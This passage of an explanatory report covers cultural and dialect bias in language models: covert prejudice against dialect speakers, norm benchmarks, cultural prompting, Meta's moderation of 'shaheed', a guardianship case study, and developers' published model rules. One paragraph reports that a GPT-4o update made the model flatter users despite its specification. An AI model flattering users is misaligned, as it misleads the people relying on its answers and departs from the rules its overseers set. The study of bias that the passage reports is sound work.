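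The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models linked to the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since their first such survey in 1933. When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

In simulated decisions tested with the same method, the models matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and standard English speakers with jobs such as professor or economist. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the tweet was in the dialect and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For a defendant already guilty of murder, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment in 27.7 per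 cent of cases for the dialect and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

Training with human ratings did little to reduce the hidden prejudice. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5, which developers had trained on such ratings, gave more favourable adjectives than GPT-3, averaging 1.05 rather than 0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2. But the adjectives linked to the dialect stayed strongly negative, at −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice. The results for Appalachian English and for texts with random errors suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the pattern.

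This is strong evidence that the models of that period had absorbed a stereotype. It is a poor guide to how many more people a court would convict if it used such software, because no court asks a model to decide a case by reading one tweet and choosing between two words. The models are also all several generations old now.

### What newer models do

Newer models treat names much more equally. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. With GPT-3.5, only the White-named applicant got an interview in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of

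(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

A large field experiment with American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Some favoured Black names by up to 3 points, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant difference.

Dialect seems to be harder to fix. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2024 to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, one in dialect and one in standard English, on 12 traits. When each tweet appeared alone, all three models rated the standard version as more articulate, with Cohen's *d* of about 0.6 to 0.7, but rated the two versions as almost equally determined. When the two versions appeared together, the gaps mostly grew, by an average of 52 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.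 Another of the three, GPT-4o mini, slightly favoured Black names in the hiring test, so a developer who tested it only with names would have concluded that it had no prejudice against Black applicants.

Some of these ratings could be innocent, because the models rated tweets rather than people, and someone could call a tweet unsophisticated without thinking less of its writer. That doesn't explain why the models also rated the dialect lower on intelligence. The comparison result matters for employers because they usually want applicants ranked rather than assessed separately. Kondapally and colleagues also tried training a small Llama model to give both versions the same score. When the model rated tweets separately, the training narrowed the gap for about half of the traits but widened it for others, including intelligence.

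The problem extends beyond American English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, and found that every model reproduced stereotypes about dialect speakers in its decisions. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada then compared standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) explained that the Nigerian varieties help to separate prejudice about race from prejudice about prestige. The researchers gave 260 sets of sentences to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and asked about the writer as a tenant, neighbour and roommate. The models again linked different varieties with different stereotypes.

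Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that ordinary tests miss this bias because it lies in the probabilities of words rather than in the final text. Whether a bias that doesn't appear in the text hurts anyone depends on how the landlord uses the model. Suppose the probability of "reliable" is 0.58 for an applicant who writes standard English and 0.53 for one who writes Pidgin. If the software prints only the more likely of "reliable" and "unreliable", both applicants pass. If it ranks fifty applicants by that probability and the landlord calls the top ten, the difference can determine who gets to see the flat.

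Accents and interview habits may also lead models to give people lower scores. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reported a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash assessed 100 interview transcripts from Britain and 100 from India, and gave the Indian ones lower scores on every measure. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region made no significant difference to the scores.

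The Indian interviews may have been weaker, since different people gave them. But the measures included self-promotion and the use of stories. An applicant who learned as a child that boasting is rude will score low on self-promotion whether a person or a model scores the interview. In that case, the insensitivity comes from the employer's choice of what to score, and a less biased model wouldn't remove it.

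Results also depend on which decision the researchers simulate. Most of the newer models in the study by Gao and colleagues favoured women for interviews. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés in versions with the same work history, and every model estimated a salary 1 to 3 per cent higher for the male version. Part of that gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that the order in which a model sees two applicants can matter about as much as the demographic differences under study.

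There appears to be no published test of how the strongest models of late 2026 judge dialect. The figures from 2024 may no longer apply, since the improvement with names shows that developers can reduce a bias they look for. But that improvement does not show that the dialect problem has gone.

### Tests of local norms

Researchers have also tested whether models can identify and follow the customs of particular places. Many of these tests measure knowledge, often with multiple-choice questions. A model needs this knowledge to treat people well, but it can correctly answer that Indians traditionally avoid eating with the left hand and still fail to use that fact when it plans a dinner.

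*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) was designed to test how well language models use cultural knowledge. It contains about 2,600 short stories based on etiquette in 75 countries, and the model must classify someone's behaviour in each story as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. In one story, a dinner guest finishes everything on his plate to show he enjoyed the meal. This breaks the test's rule for Egypt, where guests should leave a little food as a sign of abundance. Along with the story, the model is given either the rule itself, the country and a general value such as respect for the host, or only the country.

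In 2024 the best models scored below 82 per cent even when given the rule, and did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones. Two graduate students scored 95.6 per cent on a sample of the same task. Newer models have nearly caught up with the students when given the rule. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a corrected version of the task with 2,615 stories. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 92.8 per cent with the rule and 65.3 per cent with only the country.

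The second score looks poor, but most of the shortfall comes from the test. In 797 of the stories the right answer is "neither", because the authors had paired the story with a rule that doesn't apply to it. When the model sees only a country, it never sees that rule, so it can't work out that the rule is irrelevant. Gemini got none of these stories right. All its correct answers therefore came from the other 1,818 stories, and its accuracy on those was

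(0.653 × 2,615) / 1,818 = 0.94.

The model judged 94 per cent of the answerable cases correctly when given only a country's name. GPT-5.6 Luna, the other leading model in the study, was much less reliable. When it had to choose between acceptable and unacceptable, its average accuracy on the two kinds of story was about 78 per cent when given the country and 98 per cent when given the rule. An organisation that knows which norm matters should therefore state it rather than rely on the model to infer it from a country's name.

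Singh and colleagues separate whether a norm applies to a case from whether the behaviour follows it, two decisions that the original score combines. Culturally insensitive decisions often get the first one wrong by applying a norm where it doesn't belong. The five small models in the study confused the two. Even with the rule in the prompt, they were on average 38 percentage points more likely to call a relevant rule irrelevant if the behaviour broke it. A platform that uses a small model to save money could therefore miss real violations because the model treats the rules as irrelevant.

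Other tests are closer to what people use models for. *SafeWorld* (2024) asks models for advice and checks the answers against local customs and laws. A request for help planning a party, for instance, can involve something illegal in one country and normal in another. The researchers trained a model for this task that did better than GPT-4o. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024) introduced CASA, which tests whether agents shopping online or using discussion forums notice when a request or a web page conflicts with a norm. The models did much better when they answered questions than when they acted as agents.

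| Test | Task | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Judge behaviour in a story | 2,615 stories, 75 countries | 92.8% with the rule, 65.3% with the country (Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2026) |
| SafeWorld | Give advice that respects local customs and law | 2,342 questions, 50 countries | A specially trained model beat GPT-4o (2024) |
| CASA | Shop or use a forum on someone's behalf | Several countries | Awareness below 10%, violations above 40% (2024) |

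The agents of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so the CASA percentages are probably out of date. The gap between how agents answer questions and how they act matters more, because a developer who relies on a quiz would overestimate how well the agent behaves. Even CASA doesn't test decisions that affect real people. None of the three tests measures whether a model treats applicants from different countries fairly, so a model could pass all of them and still rank an Egyptian applicant below an American with the same record.

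### Values and cultural prompting

Etiquette tests have right answers, at least according to their authors. Values don't, so researchers compare a model's answers with those of people in international surveys. Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave five GPT models survey questions on subjects such as religion, trust and national pride. The answers place a respondent on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The distance between a model and a country is

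√[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²].

All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) used a different questionnaire, with 24 questions in 20 languages. The models it tested tended towards moderate positions but matched the United States best, and even models from Chinese companies were closer to the United States than to China. Rao and colleagues note that several studies found models did no better in a culture's own language than in English, so translating the questions isn't a reliable remedy.

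Tao and colleagues tried *cultural prompting*, telling the model to answer as an average person who was born and lives in a given country. For the later GPT models, this reduced the distance for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories. For the rest, the distance stayed the same or grew. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that prompting could not entirely remove the Western default. Khan and colleagues (2025), cited by Singh and colleagues, showed that small changes to the prompt can affect such measurements more than any real difference between cultures does.

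A model's answers can move closer to a country's average and still caricature its people. Suppose half the people in a country rate the importance of God in their lives at 10 out of 10 and the other half rate it at 4, so the national average is 7. A model answers 2 by default, which is 5 away from the average. After cultural prompting it always answers 10, which is only 3 away. This counts as an improvement, but the model now treats everyone in the country as devout and is wrong about half of them. If it always answered 7, the distance would be zero, although nobody in the country gave that answer.

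Some evidence suggests that telling a model about a person's culture can lead it to stereotype them. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic compared models' answers with international opinion surveys. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers towards those of people in that country, but some of the new answers relied on harmful stereotypes. Bui and colleagues found that naming a speaker's dialect increased bias more than using the dialect did, and Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their three models in side-by-side comparisons of tweets. If an employer tells a model that an applicant is Indian and asks it to allow for Indian modesty, this might help a quiet applicant but harm an outspoken one, who would now seem unusually arrogant.

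Ramsden's objection to teaching nurses lists of facts about ethnic groups applies here too. A country contains many cultures; the United States, for example, has speakers of both African American English and standard American English. Tests by country can't detect a model that serves the majority in each country well but misreads its minorities. NormAd's etiquette rules come from the Cultural Atlas, which was made to teach Australians about other cultures. The atlas draws on interviews with community members, but it describes what an outsider should know, which may differ from what people in a particular family or region expect of each other.

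A safer approach is to let the person concerned state a preference, such as "address my mother formally", and give the model that preference instead of a nationality. This won't work when the person affected never sees the prompt, as in hiring or moderation. It also doesn't settle whether a model should follow a local norm that harms someone.

### The word "shaheed" at Meta

Meta based a moderation rule on a single reading of the Arabic word "shaheed" and enforced it on a huge scale. English speakers usually translate the word as "martyr", but people also use it for someone who died in a war, an attack or an accident. Several other languages have borrowed it, and Shahid is a common first name.

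Meta bans organisations and individuals that it designates as dangerous, and its rules prohibited praise of them. Its list includes people and groups that the United States government designates as terrorists (Meta, 2023). Meta treated "shaheed" as praise whenever it referred to anyone on the list (MediaNama, 2024), so the rule covered a journalist who reported that a group had called its dead leader a shaheed, as well as a supporter who celebrated him. Meta told its Oversight Board that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

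The rule was easy to apply consistently, which matters when thousands of reviewers and automated systems handle posts. But it had them check whether a post contained a word instead of judging whether the post expressed praise. The dress-code experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues involved a similar substitution, which also produced too many violations. Software also has to work out whom a post is about, which is difficult when a listed person shares a name with thousands of others.

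Meta began to doubt the rule and asked the Oversight Board for advice in February 2023. The Board makes its decisions independently, though Meta funds it, as Dawn noted. In *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, published on 26 March 2024, the Board found that the rule restricted free expression substantially and disproportionately. It told Meta to end the blanket ban and remove such a post only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had designated.

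The main argument for the old rule is that praise of killers can encourage more killing, and a platform that acts only when a post includes something like a picture of a rifle will miss some of that praise. *Shaheed*, by CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, described the opinion as loosening the policy on glorifying violence. The Board's approach will leave up some posts that honour attackers in gentle language. But a rule that can't distinguish a news report from a celebration also removes information about the violence, mainly in posts by people who write in Arabic or in languages that borrowed the word.

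Meta accepted the main recommendation. In its response, *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)*, Meta reported that in its first tests, the Board's approach caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting speech disproportionately. The response doesn't give error rates, so outsiders can't tell from it how many harmless posts Meta still removes.

### Errors in Arabic and Hebrew

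Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to examine how it had handled posts during the fighting between Israel and Palestinian groups in May 2021. BSR reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had left harmful content up more often in Hebrew. Meta's systems also detected possible violations at much higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew.

One cause was that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Another was that it sometimes sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. BSR found no intention to favour either side, but concluded that the moderation had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression. Its public report didn't give error rates, so it shows the direction of the imbalance but not its size.

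Meta later built a Hebrew classifier, but having similar tools for each language doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the company still sets the threshold for hiding a comment. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2023 that Meta normally hid comments that its software rated at least 80 per cent likely to be hostile. After the Hamas attack that month, the company lowered this threshold to 25 per cent for comments from the Palestinian territories. If the software's percentages were accurate, three out of four comments that only just met the new threshold were not hostile.

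Meta had reason to act quickly because hateful comments had increased sharply. But a Palestinian user could now lose a comment that the company would have left up if someone in another country had written it. Comparing error rates fairly would require a random sample of posts in each language, including posts the software did not flag, and reviewers who know the writers' dialects.

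## Whose standards a decision should meet when cultures disagree

Most remedies for cultural insensitivity make a system take more account of local norms. But some local norms permit things that people elsewhere call cruel, and often some of the people who live under those norms agree.

Suppose a public fund pays for students to take degrees abroad. In its country, many families expect a father to approve his unmarried daughter's plans, so the fund asks women to attach a statement from a male guardian. Leila, who is 24, has a place to study engineering, and her father objects. The fund uses a language model to score applications and tells it to give a guardian's wishes "appropriate weight". If *M* is the score for merit and *w* is the number of points the model takes off for an objection, the final score is

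S = M − w.

Leila's merit score is 78 and the fund pays for everyone who gets at least 70, so she loses the grant if *w* is more than 8. The word "appropriate" leaves the model to choose *w*.

Saudi Arabia's official app, Absher, let male guardians grant or withdraw a woman's permission to travel. A 2019 reform allowed women aged 21 and over to travel without that permission.

### One standard for everyone

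A universalist would set *w* to zero and delete the guardian's statement from the form. International law supports this. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 says higher education should be open to everyone on merit, and a 1979 convention on discrimination against women promises them the same access to scholarships as men. The convention has 189 member states, though several, including Saudi Arabia, joined with reservations that give religious law priority.

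The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defended universal standards in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She pointed out that traditions contain dissenters, so an outsider who defers to "the culture" usually sides with its most powerful members. She also warned that people adjust their wishes to what they think possible. If Leila had withdrawn her application to avoid conflict, that would be weak evidence that she didn't want to go.

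Some critics accept the need for a common standard but object to this one's assumptions about what a person is. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi argues that Western thought defines a person by the ability to reason, and that AI inherited this ideal. He prefers ubuntu, an ethic from southern Africa in which people become persons through their relationships with others. He uses it to criticise automated decision-making for excluding marginalised communities from design, ignoring how people's lives are connected, and concentrating power.

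Mhlambi's argument supports considering Leila as well as her father, though it may seem to favour him because her departure affects the whole family. Recording his objection without asking for her reply treats her as passive in a relationship that involves them both, which is hardly consistent with ubuntu. Mhlambi also offers ubuntu as a foundation for human rights, so he disagrees with other universalists mainly about why people have rights.

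### Following local norms

A relativist would set *w* to whatever local custom requires. In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association sent it a statement defending this view. The board argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultures. It added that science had found no way to rank cultures, and that values are relative to the culture they come from. The argument was persuasive because colonial governments had long justified conquest by calling their own values universal.

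But the conclusion doesn't follow, because if all values are relative to a culture, so is the value of respecting other cultures, and a society that despises its neighbours makes no mistake. The philosopher Bernard Williams made this objection to relativism in *Morality* (1972). The anthropologists themselves hesitated to accept every custom. In their statement, they hoped that people under oppressive governments would appeal to deeper values in their own culture, and their association formally endorsed human rights in 1999.

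Relativism also gives the fund less guidance than it seems to. Customs change, and a model trained on Saudi travel records from before 2019 would enforce a rule the country has since dropped. When Leila and her father disagree about what the local norm is, the fund can't use the principle "follow the local norm" to decide which of them is right.

### A minimum with local variation above it

The political theorist Michael Walzer took a middle position in *Thick and Thin* (1994). He recalled pictures of people marching through Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what the marchers meant, although he might have disagreed with them about how to run a health service. Walzer called the morality that different societies share "thin". It consists mostly of prohibitions, such as those on murder, torture and tyranny. "Thick" morality is the full set of a society's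 values, including its ideas about how to distribute jobs, honours and university places.

Walzer thought that each society starts with a thick morality, rather than building one from a thin code, and that people discover what they share when they face something like a massacre or a dictatorship. Outsiders should therefore intervene only over the thin part. A foreign company could refuse to sell the fund any software that helps fathers imprison their daughters, but it should leave local people to argue over the criteria for scholarships. They might still decide in Leila's favour. If people in her country think of a scholarship as a reward for merit, her father's objection is irrelevant by their own standards.

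### Whether cruelty can be the minimum

A ban on cruelty is an obvious candidate for the thin part. *Putting Cruelty First* (Shklar, 1982) examines what it means to rank cruelty as the worst vice, so that nothing higher can excuse it. Shklar took the view from the French writers Montaigne and Montesquieu, who saw the Spanish conquest of the Americas as the supreme example of public cruelty. Montaigne noticed that every people finds some other people barbaric. Europeans who tortured the living were horrified by cannibals who ate the dead. In Shklar's summary of his view, differences between customs are unimportant in themselves, and "what does matter is who is cruel."

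This combines tolerance with a firm limit, as the fund needs. It can accept any custom about dress, food or family life that isn't cruel. But the limit may not help Leila, because Shklar's definition in this essay covers only physical pain. If her father objects because he thinks it improper for an unmarried woman to live alone, and she ends up in a dull job near home, many people would call the refusal unjust but not cruel. A minimum that prohibits only cruelty would permit much ordinary discrimination.

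Now suppose that her father beats her and plans to marry her to a man she fears. By almost any definition, a fund that lets him block her escape contributes to cruelty. But he sends in the same form as the worried father, and a daughter who lives with a violent father has the most to lose by telling the fund about him. The fund can't reliably tell the two cases apart, so any *w* large enough to decide the outcome gives violent fathers the same power as worried ones.

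Shklar's essay supports this reasoning. Montaigne and Montesquieu feared inequality because it makes cruelty easier, though they did not value equality for its own sake. In Montesquieu's novel *Persian Letters*, the tyrant Uzbek rules his harem from a distance through his servants and believes that the women in it love him, but one of them, Roxanne, kills herself in defiance. A guardian's assurance that his daughter agrees with him deserves similar caution. Invernizzi (2026), in *Putting Public Cruelty First*, reads Shklar as a theorist of "public cruelty", which arises where institutions entrench the gap between the weak and the powerful. The fund would entrench that gap by giving the father's word official force.

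People also disagree about what is cruel. The United Nations Convention against Torture has more than 170 member states, but its definition of torture leaves out pain that arises only from lawful punishments. In a 1992 essay on the meaning of cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment, the legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im explained why many Muslims would not accept that amputation for theft is cruel. They believe God commanded it and that it spares the thief worse suffering after death. An-Na'im hoped that debate among Muslims would restrict the punishment, but he doubted that outsiders could restrict it by calling it cruel.

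Shklar thought that a religious person can hate cruelty intensely, but that putting it first places someone outside revealed religion, because doing so means judging human conduct without reference to God. She begins her essay with a gentle Catholic friend who rejected this ranking, and ends it doubting that many people would accept all its consequences. So people widely agree that cruelty is bad, but far fewer agree that it outweighs everything else. Opposing cruelty works as a shared minimum against violence that nobody tries to justify. It works least well when people justify violence by law or religion, which is when a minimum would be most useful.

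### Agreeing on a procedure

People who disagree about what a decision should be may still agree on how to make it. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued in *Justice Is Conflict* (1999) that disagreement about values is permanent, and that the one principle every society can recognise is to hear both sides. Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could fairly accept, instead of trying to identify the true morality.

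For the fund, this would mean publishing *w* and the reasons for it, letting Leila answer her father's statement in private, and letting her appeal to someone who can change the result. Some of these steps help even if *w* is badly chosen, because she would learn that her father's objection, rather than her grades, was the reason she didn't get the grant.

In 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a model and vote on each other's proposals. They then trained a model on the resulting rules. The experiment showed that a company can turn public votes into training rules, but all the participants lived in one country.

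Procedures aren't neutral either. A father who believes that a daughter has no standing to argue with him will reject the hearing itself. Hampshire's principle therefore includes a modest but substantive judgment that Leila counts as one of the sides. Without that judgment, the procedure would only confirm the power of those who already have it.

### Who speaks for a culture

Saudi women have campaigned both for and against the guardianship system. In 2009 a group of women started a campaign called "My guardian knows what's best for me", and in 2016 more than 14,000 people signed a petition to end the system. If a foreign developer had asked only one of these groups what Saudi culture requires, the answer would have been sincere but incomplete.

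The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin warned in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that those who speak for a group are mostly its older men. She wanted young women in particular to take part in any negotiation over a group's customs, since older women may have come to support them. A developer who consults only religious leaders and family associations about Leila's application would make the mistake Okin warned against.

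An opinion poll is an improvement, but it can hide the same problem. Suppose 60 per cent of adults in Leila's country want guardians' objections to count, and only 30 per cent of women aged 18 to 30 agree. If those women are 15 per cent of adults, support among everyone else is

(0.60 − 0.15 × 0.30) / 0.85 = 0.65.

Almost all of the national majority are people the rule will never stop from studying abroad. Ramsden's standard of cultural safety, by which the person served judges the service, would give much more weight to the young women. It would not fully settle the question, because nearly a third of them support the rule. The fund could let those women ask their fathers for advice without imposing a father's veto on the rest.

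Shklar noted an opposite danger, that people who hate cruelty are tempted to idealise its victims, as Montaigne did with peasants. Leila's opinion matters because the decision is about her life, even if she is no wiser than her father.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports the largest attempt to measure moral disagreement about automated decisions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues used a website to ask visitors whom a driverless car should kill if its brakes failed. They collected 39.6 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor normally saw 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people at risk and whether they were crossing legally.

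Because the site combined these factors at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that someone would be spared. Being young rather than old, for example, raised that chance by 49 percentage points. Most visitors also preferred to save people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

The team then grouped 130 countries by their answers. A Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. An Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. A Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence, had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets and a stronger one for sparing women over men. Visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally.

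Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) proposed using such answers to make decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, they used choices from 1.3 million visitors to build a program that predicts how voters would judge a new dilemma and picks the collective favourite. Applying this method to the fund would mean surveying each country and setting *w* to match.

The Moral Machine data are a poor basis for that. Visitors chose to take part, and many were young men with a university education. The website also forced them to choose between victims. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people choose to treat everyone equally, most did. Many visitors may therefore have ranked lives only because the website required it.

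Even a perfect survey would not show what is right. Many visitors preferred to save an executive over a homeless person, and no government should program that preference into a car. In 2017 a German ethics commission had already ruled out any choice of victims by age, sex or physical condition. Awad and colleagues argued that rules written by experts will fail if the public rejects them, which is a good reason to conduct surveys, but they did not claim that popular preferences have moral authority. The fund could use a poll in Leila's country to estimate how many complaints it would get if it ignored guardians, but not to determine whether it should ignore them.

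### What people want from AI

Surveys may be more useful when they ask what kind of system people would like to deal with. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one imagined use of AI, such as managing a home, teaching or monitoring wildlife, then chose between statements in nine pairs to describe the ideal system. The table gives the share who chose the more active AI in four of those pairs.

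| The ideal AI | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Keeps a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| Deals with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Ge and colleagues relate this to two ideas of the self. In one, common among European Americans, a person is separate from the surroundings and tries to influence them. In the other, common in China, people and their surroundings influence each other. The researchers expected African Americans, who are familiar with both ideas, to fall in between, and the results mostly matched this.

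Software that stays in the background until someone gives it an order is therefore one culture's idea of good design. But the groups differed less over control than readers might infer from the table. On a five-point scale, Chinese participants rated human control over AI at about 3.7 on average, and European Americans rated it only about half a point higher.

The fund can't use the study to decide how to treat Leila. None of the uses involved granting or refusing someone a benefit, and Ge and colleagues asked how much control "people" should have without saying which people. The Chinese participants were also younger than the European Americans, and the researchers stress that each group varies internally. A developer could reasonably use the results to offer different styles of interaction, but not to guess how much say a particular woman wants her father to have.

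### What developers have written down

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for how their models should handle such disagreements. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reports that the company revised the document on 29 October 2026 so that models would use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it also adds a default that models follow relevant social norms.

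Under the new Spec, care includes following those norms and attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The two conflict in Leila's case because the norm favours her father, while her circumstances weigh in her favour.

OpenAI also has "red lines" that take precedence over such defaults. Its *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits the use of its models for persecution or for "targeted or scaled exclusion" anywhere in the world, and Mowshowitz (2026) found these red lines unchanged in the new version, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A tool that rejects thousands of women because of their fathers could well count as scaled exclusion. But OpenAI doesn't specify in the red line whether a lawful custom is an exception, and the Spec generally gives organisations that build products on the models broad freedom to instruct them.

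OpenAI is more definite about its own products. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which describes pilots of local versions of ChatGPT, allows local norms to affect language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". If the law requires an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. If Leila asked a local version whether she may travel alone, it could answer more formally than the American version but would have to give her the same facts.

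Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. Under it, Claude should act, where feasible, in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and should avoid reducing the world's diversity. On disputed political questions, Claude should normally give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself, but avoid false balance where the facts are clear. The constitution leaves open whether there is a true universal ethics, but either way Claude should keep to norms that most people share, such as opposition to torture, exploitation and abuse. These norms closely resemble Walzer's thin morality.

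| | Model Spec | Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that apply everywhere | Red lines on grave harms, including persecution and large-scale exclusion | A few absolute prohibitions, and a strong default towards widely shared norms |
| Local custom | Follow relevant social norms by default | Respect different traditions and ways of life |
| Disputed values | Approach questions objectively unless someone asks for a particular perspective | Give balanced information and look for terms that different sides could accept |

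Both documents therefore set a minimum standard and allow local variation above it, and Anthropic's also borrows from the procedural view. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in a hard case. Leila's application would be a better example. A rule could settle it in advance if OpenAI had written one. A model that relies on its character might notice something wrong with the guardian's statement, but the fund couldn't be sure it would every time.

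In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the new Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". This protects a woman well when she tells ChatGPT that she intends to follow her father's advice. It doesn't help Leila much, because the fund's staff give the model its instructions and she never talks to it.

Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that models will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour, and cited an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users although the Spec prohibited this. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version of the Spec.

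The fund should therefore not leave *w* to the model. It has good reason to set *w* to zero, because it can't tell which objections come from violent fathers and because the women who would lose their grants had the least say in the custom. It can respect local norms in other ways, such as offering places in women's residences or, if the applicant wants, inviting parents to meet staff. If the law requires a guardian's consent, the fund can't remove the requirement on its own, but it can keep the objection out of the merit score and tell Leila exactly why she was refused.

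## Finding likely failures before a system is used

Leila's scholarship fund could have found the flaw in its form before anyone applied by asking what would happen if a violent father filled it in. Engineers developed structured ways of asking such questions for aircraft, cars and power stations, and some developers now use them on software that makes decisions about people. But a team can list only the failures it can imagine, and people who have never lived with a custom seldom think of the ways a system could violate it. Who takes part therefore matters at least as much as which method they use.

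### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team divides a product or process into steps and works out how each could go wrong. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes seven stages, which the table applies to an invented example. An Australian clinic uses automated calls to remind patients of appointments. An Aboriginal patient has died, but his name is still on the list. His sister answers the phone and hears a recorded voice say his name. If her community avoids saying the names of the dead, the call may upset her far more than the system's designers would expect.

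| Stage | Entry for the reminder call |
|---|---|
| 1. Function | Remind a patient of an appointment |
| 2. Failure mode | The recording names a patient who has died |
| 3. Effect, with severity | Distress to the family: developers say 2, elders say 8 |
| 4. Cause, with frequency | The clinic updates its list weeks after a death: 5 |
| 5. Control, with difficulty of detection | Staff read complaints, but most families just hang up: 8 |
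| 6. Priority | 80 or 320 |
| 7. Action | Leave the name out of the recording |

Each score runs from 1 to 10, with 10 for the most severe, the most frequent or the hardest to detect. The team multiplies them:

priority = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection

developers: 2 × 5 × 8 = 80

elders: 8 × 5 × 8 = 320.

Hospitals commonly act on any priority above 125, so under that rule the developers would leave the recording alone and the elders would change it. The developers aren't callous, but they see the call as much like a wrong number, and they wouldn't learn otherwise from the phone system's records, which log the call as completed.

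Inviting one elder to the meeting may not be enough. If nine developers score the severity at 2 and one elder scores it at 8, the average is 2.6 and the priority is 104, still below 125. The people who would suffer the effect should set the severity score, and the developers, who know the software, should estimate how often it will fail.

The method leaves this choice open. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. Many liked the method's orderly stages, but they wanted the analysis to specify who suffers each effect, and were unsure how far to protect the company's interests rather than the public's. These were first impressions, because the interviewer had explained the method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example.

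### What the method finds and misses

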